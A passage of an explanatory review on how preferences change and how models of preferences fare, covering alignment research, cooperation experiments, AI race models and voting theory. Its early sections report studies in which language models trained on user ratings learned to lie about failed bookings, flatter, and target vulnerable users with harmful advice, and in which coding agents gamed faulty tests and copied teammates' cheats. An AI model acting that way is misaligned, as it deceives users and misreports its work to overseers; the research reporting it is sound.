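In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) instead treat alignment as the problem of controlling how AI systems affect the development of people's preferences, which they describe as layered, from momentary wants to lasting values. They want preferences to change in ways that people endorse on reflection and that don't result from manipulation. They point out that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose.

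To apply such a standard, a system has to tell these changes apart, but a preference ranking looks the same whether someone puts career before family out of ambition or under social pressure. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore call for "thick models of value", which would also represent the reasons behind a choice. They acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical.

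### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns when its reward comes directly from users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

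Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who rewarded it for doing so. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to recognize them from their background information and behaved properly with everyone else.

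The remedies worked only in part. Mixing in safety data did little in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) often showed no change.

Most of these tactics exploit what users already want or can't see. In the setting closest to the gossip app, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the risks because simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and later gave better ratings. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training over as many as ten was too unstable to make harmful behaviour much more common. So the experiments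 didn't really test the prediction that planning further ahead makes influence more worthwhile.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

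The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

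This is good evidence that immediate approval can be a poor guide to what serves users. It doesn't show that the model changed anyone's preferences, and a few days would be a short time to detect such a change. Kanwal and Tran cite a more direct test of influence on people, in which researchers placed simple automated agents in a network of human participants. The agents encouraged certain pairs to cooperate, and cooperation rose across the network. Even so, the participants may have changed their behavior without changing what they wanted.

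### AI agents that copy cheating

AI systems' dispositions can shift too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty visible test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade the agents to write code just to pass the test and told them to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

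Part of the difference between working alone and in a team came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With no teammate's work to see, 30 of 68 agents cheated when given this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Agents also cheated more when they saw a cheat. When Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, cheating rose from 44% with none to 96% with one.

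Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set to cheat in every round, and no code was labelled as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating, so the 44% figure can't be generalized to other tasks.

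The effect also varied between models. Most of Vaid's experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a code repository, and Claude Code copied it in none of 200 runs.

The agents' preferences may have changed, although their weights, the numbers that training sets, had not. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. A modeller could keep the assumption of fixed preferences by saying that the agents always wanted to pass the test and learned how from the record. But a modeller who estimated those preferences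 from agents working alone would still have expected very little cheating in teams.

### When fixed preferences are good enough

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a fixed reward function can be appropriate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving math homework. People usually know how to trade cost against quality when they shop, and a system that only buys one basket of groceries has little chance to change their tastes. The off-switch game covers a single decision, so fixed preferences are also a fair approximation there, unless the robot's request itself changes the human's preferences.

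The assumption that preferences stay fixed can also be false but harmless. Suppose a month of gossip raises the value Ana puts on gossip from 3 to only 5, and she still values news at 6. Then showing news in both months is best under all three ways of scoring. A modeller can therefore check whether a realistic change in preferences would alter the system's best choice.

If preferences drift for reasons unrelated to the system, such as ageing, designers may only need to measure them again from time to time. This doesn't work if the system causes the drift, because each new measurement will record preferences that the system has produced.

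To tell these cases apart, researchers can compare how preferences develop with and without the system, which is how Carroll and colleagues' framework defines influence. They could randomly give some people access, ask everyone the same questions before and after, and compare the changes. Suppose the share who prefer gossip rises from 40% to 55% among people with the app and from 40% to 48% among the rest. The app would then account for about 7 of the 15 percentage points. Both groups need to be asked the same questions because, as Kanwal and Tran note, the wording of a question can affect what people prefer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

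Researchers who measure only the average change across users could miss the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If an app moved 2% of its users by 50 points on a 100-point scale and had no effect on the rest, the average would move by only 1 point. Researchers would need to look separately at the people most likely to be vulnerable, over months rather than days.

Such an experiment measures influence but doesn't show whether people welcome it. Asking them afterwards isn't enough, since Ana may be glad of her new taste for gossip because the app gave it to her. Researchers could ask people at the start which changes they would accept, but Ana might then have ruled out the piano.

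## Do models of self-interested players predict cooperation and AI races?

Many models of cooperation and of AI races assume that each player cares only about their own payoff. Economists have tested this assumption in the laboratory for decades, often with the public goods game. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens per round to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it was worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it up.

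If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If one contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do, and four selfish players end up with only 20 each.

This prediction was fairly accurate. In the tenth and last round, between 53% and 75% of people contributed nothing, and the rest contributed little. But Fehr and Gächter also let players pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing who had contributed. The first token a player spent cut another player's earnings for the round by 10%. Selfish players would never pay for this in the last round, so the option should have made no difference. Yet in groups that stayed together, 82.5% of people contributed everything in the last round. The same people played with and without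 punishment, so differences between people don't explain the change.

The selfish model may also have been right about the game without punishment for the wrong reason. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline in contributions to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to give a little less than them. If everyone starts by giving 10 tokens and then gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall to about 1.3 tokens each by the tenth round, even though nobody is a pure free rider.

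### Offers in 15 small-scale societies

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer as little as possible. In industrial societies, the average offer is about 44% of the sum, and responders reject offers below 20% about half the time.

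Almost all the early evidence came from university students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, therefore ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, usually for a day or two's wages. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. Responders varied just as much:

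| Group | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza in small camps, Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Ache, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 |

The selfish model failed in every society, though not always in the same way. Machiguenga responders behaved much as it predicts, but proposers still offered far more than the minimum. The Gnau and the Au rejected offers of more than half about as often as low offers. In both societies, accepting a large gift creates an obligation to the giver.

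Fear of rejection could explain why selfish students make generous offers, since their offers come close to maximizing their income given how often responders reject. It doesn't explain the offers of the Ache, who rejected nothing and still offered half. In *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) also considered whether proposers offered more to avoid risk, and judged this unlikely to be an important explanation. However, rejections were so rare in some societies that the most profitable offer is hard to estimate.

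Two features of a society, how much its people gain from working together and how much they trade in markets, accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers. A person's age, sex and relative wealth had no significant effect. Henrich and colleagues conclude that everyday economic life shapes people's preferences. If so, an economist who replaced the assumption of selfishness with preferences measured in one society could still be badly wrong about another.

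### A utility function for fairness

The best-known alternative to pure selfishness comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. They assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones who come off worse. If person i receives xᵢ in a group of n people, their utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) × (total amount by which others are ahead of i) − βᵢ/(n − 1) × (total amount by which i is ahead of others).

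Here α measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. Neither is related to the α and β of earlier sections. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α. A selfish person has α = β = 0.

In the ultimatum game, a responder offered a share s below one half gets s − α(1 − 2s) by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so they reject any share below α/(1 + 2α). If α is 1, they reject anything below a third. The formula therefore explains why people turn down money. But it can't explain why some Au and Gnau responders reject offers of half or more, because it implies that everyone accepts them. Rejecting such an offer would remove any advantage the responder had, but they would lose their whole share.

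### One selfish player, one fair-minded player

Fehr and Schmidt's central result is that the rules of a game determine whether selfish or fair-minded people decide the outcome. One example is a public goods game with four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, where a fair-minded player has α = 1.5 and β = 0.75.

Four fair-minded players can cooperate without punishment. If all contribute everything, each has a utility of 32. A player who kept their tokens would have 44, but being 20 ahead of everyone else would lower their utility to 44 − 0.75 × 20 = 29.

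If a selfish player replaces one of them, that player contributes nothing. Each of the other three then has 24 tokens, 20 fewer than the selfish player, for a utility of 24 − 0.5 × 20 = 14. If one of the three stopped contributing, that player would have 36 tokens, the same as the selfish player and 20 more than each of the two remaining contributors. Stopping would raise that player's utility to 36 − 0.25 × 40 = 26, so they stop. The other two then have even more reason to stop, and contributions fall to zero even though three of the four players care a lot about fairness.

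Next, suppose there are three selfish players and only one fair-minded player, and anyone can pay 0.15 tokens to destroy one token of another player's earnings. If all four are contributing everything and one selfish player stops, the fair-minded player can spend about 3.5 tokens to destroy 23.5 of that player's tokens, which leaves both with about 20.5. This raises the fair-minded player's utility from 14 to about 17, so the threat to punish is credible. A selfish player would therefore end up with about 20.5 by stopping and 32 by contributing, so none of them stops.

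The average preferences in this last group are α = 0.375 and β = 0.19. If all four players had these preferences, none would punish, because destroying a token would be worth at most 0.125 to them and cost 0.15. Without a threat of punishment, none would contribute. A model that gives every player the average preferences would therefore predict no cooperation in a group that can cooperate fully.

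In the group with one fair-minded player, full cooperation is stable, but so is everyone contributing nothing if they all expect the others to contribute nothing. Fehr and Schmidt argue that players will naturally settle on full contributions, the best outcome that treats everyone alike.

Fehr and Schmidt also checked whether one preference distribution could fit several games. They chose a distribution to match offers and rejections in the ultimatum game, then applied it to the public goods game. It implied that about 61% of randomly chosen groups of four could sustain cooperation with punishment, and hardly any could without it. In the experiment with punishment, about 80% of people cooperated fully. They call the test crude, but it is stricter than fitting new preferences to each game.

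Higher contributions don't always leave people better off, because punishment destroys earnings. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, game length and whether players could chat. The experiment was one of the largest of its kind, with 7,100 participants in 360 conditions. In the first wave, allowing punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had, but lowered a measure of group earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. On this measure, 0 is what a group earns when nobody contributes, and 1 is what it earns when everybody contributes everything.

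The effect of punishment on earnings varied widely between conditions. In the second wave, punishment lowered the earnings measure from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Whether players could communicate was the best single predictor of the effect, but the influence of most features depended on other features. For example, how much a longer game helped punishment work depended on whether players could communicate. So even someone who knows that people punish free riders can't predict whether allowing punishment will raise earnings without knowing the game's other rules.

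### Where the selfish model works

The selfish model predicts behavior very well in some competitive markets. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, nine players each offered to share a sum with a single responder, who could accept only the highest offer. Within five or six rounds, competition drove the offers up until the responder got essentially the whole sum. This happened in all four countries where researchers ran the experiment, although behavior in the ultimatum game differed between those countries.

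Fehr and Schmidt prove that their fair-minded players would do the same, whatever their α and β. A proposer who dislikes inequality can't prevent it by making a modest offer, because another proposer will win with a higher one. The proposer can only choose whether to be the winner. Assuming that these players are selfish is therefore false, but it doesn't change the prediction for this market.

The assumption of self-interest stops being harmless if one person can undo the deal. If the winning proposer can withdraw after the responder has chosen, a proposer who hates being far behind may cancel a lopsided deal and leave everyone with nothing. The responder may therefore prefer a more equal offer that is likely to stand. For a similar reason, Fehr and Schmidt expect fairness to matter more in labour markets than in most markets for goods. An employee who feels underpaid can work less hard,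 while a shopper has no comparable way to retaliate.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known toy model of competition between AI developers. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is a success with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but when μ is small, a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by choosing a lower safety level.

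Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which loses ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

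s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

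In this model, more teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. So does more information about the teams' capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows it is weak has to cut safety to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind could lose by being careful.

The result about the number of teams has an exception. If μ is 4, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

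The teams in this model differ in capability, but they all have the same enmity towards one another and put the same value on avoiding disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention different levels of enmity as a possible refinement, and a small extension of the model shows why it could matter. Suppose there are two teams that know nothing about capabilities, and μ is 1. If both have an enmity of 0.5, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. If one has an enmity of 1 and the other 0, the average is still 0.5, but the hostile team lowers its safety to 0.82 and the risk rises to 12%. As in the public goods game, giving every player the average preference produces the wrong answer.

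### Races between unlike competitors

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found an even stronger dependence on one player. Players in the model may value winning differently, and everyone's survival is at risk if unsafe activity passes an unknown threshold. All players still choose the same level of activity in equilibrium, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels are possible. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues usually found.

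*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gets a result closer to the original. In its model, firms developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the firms favour speed and raises the risk. In large enough markets, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the size of the market.

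In another group of models, teams play either safe or unsafe and tend to copy others who earn more, rather than calculating their best choice. In *To regulate or not* (2019), every team competes with every other, and the need for regulation depends on how long the race will last. Suppose the prize is close and unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast. Two unsafe teams finish sooner than two safe ones but may lose everything in a disaster. Both would be better off safe if 1.5 × (1 − p) < 1, where p is the probability of disaster, so p must be above 33%. But an unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe one, so safety prevails only when p is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, teams end up playing unsafe even though they would all be better off safe. When the prize is far away, society may instead need teams to take more risks than they would choose.

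*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) kept the same payoffs but changed who competes with whom. Arranging teams on a grid, each with four neighbours, made almost no difference. Unsafe play fell markedly when a few teams had far more connections than the rest. In a long race, forcing only the best-connected team to always play safe was usually enough to make the whole population of about 1,000 teams play safe, even when society would have gained from more risk.

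Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest encouraging this kind of diversity as a way out of the race. But when they divided each team's payoff by its number of connections, the results went back to nearly what they were when all teams were alike. So the benefit came from well-connected teams earning more in total and attracting imitators, not from varied connections alone. It is also unclear what a network of 1,000 teams implies for the handful of companies that train the most advanced AI systems.

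In all of these models, competition can push developers to take risks they would all be better off avoiding. However, adding competitors does not always make a race more dangerous. The best policy also differs between models, and in some of them regulation is justified only for certain levels of risk or lengths of race.

### People in an AI race

None of these models was based on measurements of how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race game online. In each round, a player moved 1 step by choosing Safe or 1.5 steps by choosing Unsafe, which also gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The leader won a prize of 100 but risked losing everything. That risk rose with the leader's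 share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate strategies that earn more. At its main settings, the model predicts Unsafe choices 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. People's choices did not differ significantly between these two risk levels. The model came closer to their behaviour when earnings had much less influence on which strategies spread and players switched strategies at random more often.

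Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict how they played either. Their rival's previous choice was a better predictor. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. The coding agents described earlier copied their teammates' cheating in a similar way.

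The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned either analysis in advance. They recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more often people would choose Safe without one.

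### AI agents with social preferences

AI researchers have also built agents that take one another's payoffs into account. In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind gave a version of Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, which penalises inequality, to agents that learned by trial and error in simple video games. In one game, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean a river. The agents with this utility function learned to cooperate better than selfish ones. In 2020 Kevin McKee and colleagues varied how much weight each agent gave to the others' rewards. Agents trained in mixed populations learned more broadly useful behaviour than agents trained among others with the same weight. The researchers chose the preferences in both cases, so the experiments show what effects such preferences can have but are not evidence of which preferences an AI system will have.

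Language models arrive with dispositions that nobody wrote down as a formula. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven of them play the two-player race and compared them with the people in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. These are the shares of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
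| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano nearly matches the human average, but it plays different sequences of moves. Pham and colleagues sorted the games using 11 common patterns of play. People used all 11, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them. Every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns. A race model with identical players may therefore describe several copies of one language model better than it describes several people, though the different language models have little in common.

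These dispositions also depend on the prompt. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was in the lead and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, the model chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%).

These choices are good evidence of a model's preferences only if the model can follow the game. In the main test of understanding, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 37% of those about the current state of the race and 17% of those about the expected payoff. A model with no preference for risk may still choose Unsafe because it wrongly calculates that it is behind.

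## How much does it prove that a result holds across many preference distributions?

The AI race models described above give developers different goals and rules, but in all of them competition can push developers into risks they would all rather avoid. This shared result seems to be evidence about real AI companies, though all the models are false in some ways, and philosophers have argued for decades about what agreement among false models can show.

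### Agreement among false models

The biologist Richard Levins made the classic case for robustness analysis in 1966. Nobody could measure everything that a fully detailed model of an ecosystem would need, so Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models, each simplified in a different way. If they all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of any one model.

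Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models may agree because of something they share with one another rather than with the world. *Robustness, Evidence, and Uncertainty* (Wüthrich 2017) sets out the argument a defender seems to need, which is that one of these models is true and each of them implies the result, so the result is true. This is valid, but the first premise is false if every model is idealized. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright makes the same point about economists who try thirty equations and always get the same answer. If the correct equation is a thirty-first, we learn nothing from the other thirty.

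Agreement among measurements is much better evidence than agreement among Cartwright's thirty equations, which can't all be true and don't measure anything. The physicist Jean Perrin determined the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance in thirteen ways, using phenomena as different as radioactivity and the jiggling of small particles in a liquid. The assumptions behind his methods could all be true together, and it would be a strange coincidence if thirteen faulty methods gave the same number.

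The philosopher Michael Weisberg gives agreement among models a more modest role. Once several models give the same result, the modeller looks for a shared structure that produces it, then asks under what conditions that structure fails to produce it. In a standard model of predators and prey, for example, the average number of prey is proportional to the predators' death rate m, and the average number of predators is proportional to the prey's growth rate r. A pesticide that kills both species at rate d raises the death rate to m + d and lowers the growth rate to r − d. If m is 0.2, r is 0.5 and d is 0.1, prey become 50% more common and predators 20% less common.

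Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman found the same effect when they limited the growth of the prey population, and again when they simulated individual animals. In all these models, predators need prey in order to multiply, and predators kill prey. If a real ecosystem works this way and nothing else interferes, the pesticide will favour the prey. Only fieldwork can show whether a particular ecosystem has this structure.

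In 2010 Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni gave a similar defense of robustness analysis in economics. They separated assumptions about the causes an economist wants to study from assumptions that only make the mathematics easier. If a result still holds when the economist replaces the second kind, it is less likely to be a mathematical accident, and evidence for the assumed causes then supports the result too. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova replied that economists can rarely replace all the convenient assumptions, and that the models they compare usually share many of them. *True Lies* (2022) concludes more generally that scientists aren't justified in believing an idealized theory until they have eliminated its idealizations, which robustness analysis doesn't necessarily do.

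The Schelling dispute supports the critics. Bruch and Mare's result held for more than one smooth preference but depended on the high level of noise in their main simulations. Still, van de Rijt and colleagues discovered this by varying the noise. Robustness analysis is a good way to find out which assumptions matter, even though it can't show that the others are true.

Replacing a false assumption with a true one is a different test from replacing it with other false ones. Suppose a voting problem occurs in 5% of elections under each of ten invented preference distributions, but in 20% under a distribution measured in the population of interest. If the measurement is good, 20% is the better estimate, and the matching results from the invented distributions show only that those ten had something in common.

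### All, most or measured

A researcher who calls a result robust to people's preferences may mean that it holds for every preference distribution, for most of them, or for those close to measured data.

Some properties of instant-runoff voting, often called ranked-choice voting in the United States, hold for every possible set of ballots. Voters rank the candidates, and the count repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to each voter's next choice, until someone has a majority. Ties aside, this method can't elect a candidate who would lose to every other candidate one-on-one, because the winner has to beat the last remaining rival. We can rely on this without surveying voters. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Split Cycle*, similarly prove that their voting method, which discards the narrowest victory in each majority cycle, always leaves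 at least one candidate undefeated.

A claim that fails this test may still be reliable in practice, because the populations for which it fails may never occur. RLHF can lose almost all of the possible average utility in the worst case, but the measured losses described earlier were far smaller.

Researchers can often prove more by ruling out some preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be ordered along a line, such as from left to right, so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from that voter's favourite in either direction. With candidates A, B and C in that order, nobody ranks B last. So if A has the most last places, a majority ranks A last, A loses to both rivals, and instant-runoff voting can't elect A. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, use this argument to prove that instant-runoff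 voting never elects the candidate with the most last places when preferences are single-peaked. But in 11 of the 401 American elections they examined, the winner did have the most last places after they filled in incomplete ballots. The proof is correct, so the rankings in those 11 elections were not single-peaked.

A claim about "most" distributions depends on how we count them. Suppose 100 people choose between two options. If each of them flips a coin, there is a 96% chance that between 40 and 60 choose the first option. If we instead treat every total from 0 to 100 votes for the first option as equally likely, the chance is 21%. Both methods seem neutral, but the first almost always produces close votes and the second often produces landslides. With three candidates, instant-runoff voting elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score 2.8% of the time under the first method and 1.8%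 under the second.

Whether a preference distribution is a hard test depends on how people act on their preferences, so we can't avoid this problem by finding out which preferences are generally troublesome. Kloeckner (2022), in *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting*, simulated approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, and let voters change their ballots after each poll. The polls sometimes repeated in a cycle, which could lead to a bad winner. Kloeckner tried several ways of generating preferences and two rules for responding to polls. The preferences that produced the fewest bad cycles under one rule produced the most under the other, where the rate could exceed 15%.

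Measured distributions avoid arbitrary counting, but a survey covers one population at one time. If 52% of 400 respondents prefer an option, researchers can resample the survey by drawing 400 of its answers at random, allowing repeats, thousands of times. The option will lack a majority in about a fifth of these new samples, so 400 responses are too few to establish that most people prefer it. Resampling measures the error from asking too few people, but it doesn't measure the error from a misleading question or an unrepresentative group of respondents.

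### Ways of generating preferences

Researchers who lack data usually generate rankings from a few standard families. The simplest is impartial culture, which makes every ranking equally likely. Other families build in some kind of agreement:

- In an urn model, each voter draws a ranking from an urn and returns it with extra copies, so later voters are more likely to choose it too. With three candidates and one extra copy, the second voter matches the first 2 times in 7, compared with 1 in 6 under impartial culture.
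- In a Mallows model, voters share a central ranking but deviate from it. Each swap of two neighbouring candidates multiplies a ranking's probability by a number φ between 0 and 1. With three candidates and φ = 0.5, 38% of voters hold the central ranking and 5% hold its exact reverse.
- In a spatial model, voters and candidates have positions on one or more issues, and voters prefer candidates who are closer to them. With one issue, preferences are single-peaked.

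Testing a claim on several of these families can cover less than it seems to if they produce similar rankings. Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing a Map of Elections*, therefore plot elections as points, with similar elections close together. Four extreme cases serve as landmarks: all voters agree; every ranking is equally common; half the voters hold one ranking and half hold its reverse; and voters agree only on which candidates are in the better half. The map shows which regions a test has missed. It also shows that real elections rarely come near the third landmark, although some models often produce elections that do. *Expected Frequency Matrices of Elections* (2022) reports that political elections, sports results and surveys tend to form separate clusters, so data from one may be a poor substitute for data from another.

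Such maps would help, because researchers often test very few cases. Szufa and colleagues cite a review of more than 120 papers with experiments on ranked elections. About half of those papers used a single source of data, often impartial culture.

However, the map can miss differences between elections because, to save computing time, it usually compares only how often each candidate appears in each position. If three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, each candidate comes first, second and third equally often, just as when all six rankings are equally common. The map therefore puts both elections at the same point, though the first has a majority cycle and the second has only ties. A researcher studying majority cycles could cover the whole map and still miss the important cases.

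### Adding noise to the worst case

A worst case may matter little if tiny changes to people's preferences make it disappear. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, studies this with smoothed analysis, a method computer scientists developed to explain why some algorithms run fast in practice despite being very slow in the worst case. An adversary chooses the voters' underlying preferences, and random noise then changes each voter's ranking independently. Xia asks how likely a voting problem is after the noise when the adversary has chosen the preferences that make it most likely.

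Noise can make some problems, such as ties, rare. An adversary can split voters evenly between two options, but if noise turns each vote into a fair coin flip, the chance of an exact tie is about 8% with 100 voters and 0.8% with 10,000.

List's result about voters who lean towards Condorcet's pattern implies that a majority cycle can survive random noise. If the adversary divides voters equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, a large electorate will almost certainly have a cycle even after noise replaces 20% of rankings with random ones. Xia proves that, for a fixed number of options and under mild conditions, the worst-case chance of a cycle either shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows or doesn't go to zero. It shrinks exponentially if the adversary may choose only noisy versions of one shared ranking.

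*Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) finds the same division for other properties of voting rules. Noise helps when the bad cases lie close to a boundary where a few votes would change the result, and it doesn't help when they fill a larger region. So smoothed analysis can show, without assuming a particular preference distribution, that a worst case is too fragile to worry about. But it assumes that the noise is independent from person to person. If one false news story misleads half the voters in the same direction, their errors won't cancel out.

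### Two tests of instant-runoff voting

McCune and Wilson's study shows what happens when researchers apply several of these tests to one question. They wanted to know how often instant-runoff voting elects the least popular of three candidates. A candidate might be the least popular by having the lowest Borda score, the most last places, or the lowest total utility, which in their spatial models means the greatest total distance from voters. (They also used a fourth measure, based on first and second choices.) They ran 100,000 simulated elections for each spatial model and compared the results with real ballots. These are the rates at which the winner was the least popular candidate when every ballot was complete, or when they had filled in the gaps:

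| | Lowest Borda score | Most last places | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One issue, most voters near the centre | 1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |
| One issue, two equal camps | 8.9% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Two issues, two equal camps on each | 12.1% | 8.5% | 2.7% |
| 401 American elections | 0.2% | 2.7% | unknown |
| 325 Australian elections | 0.3% | 5.8% | unknown |
| 1,128 Scottish elections | 1.5% | 9.0% | unknown |

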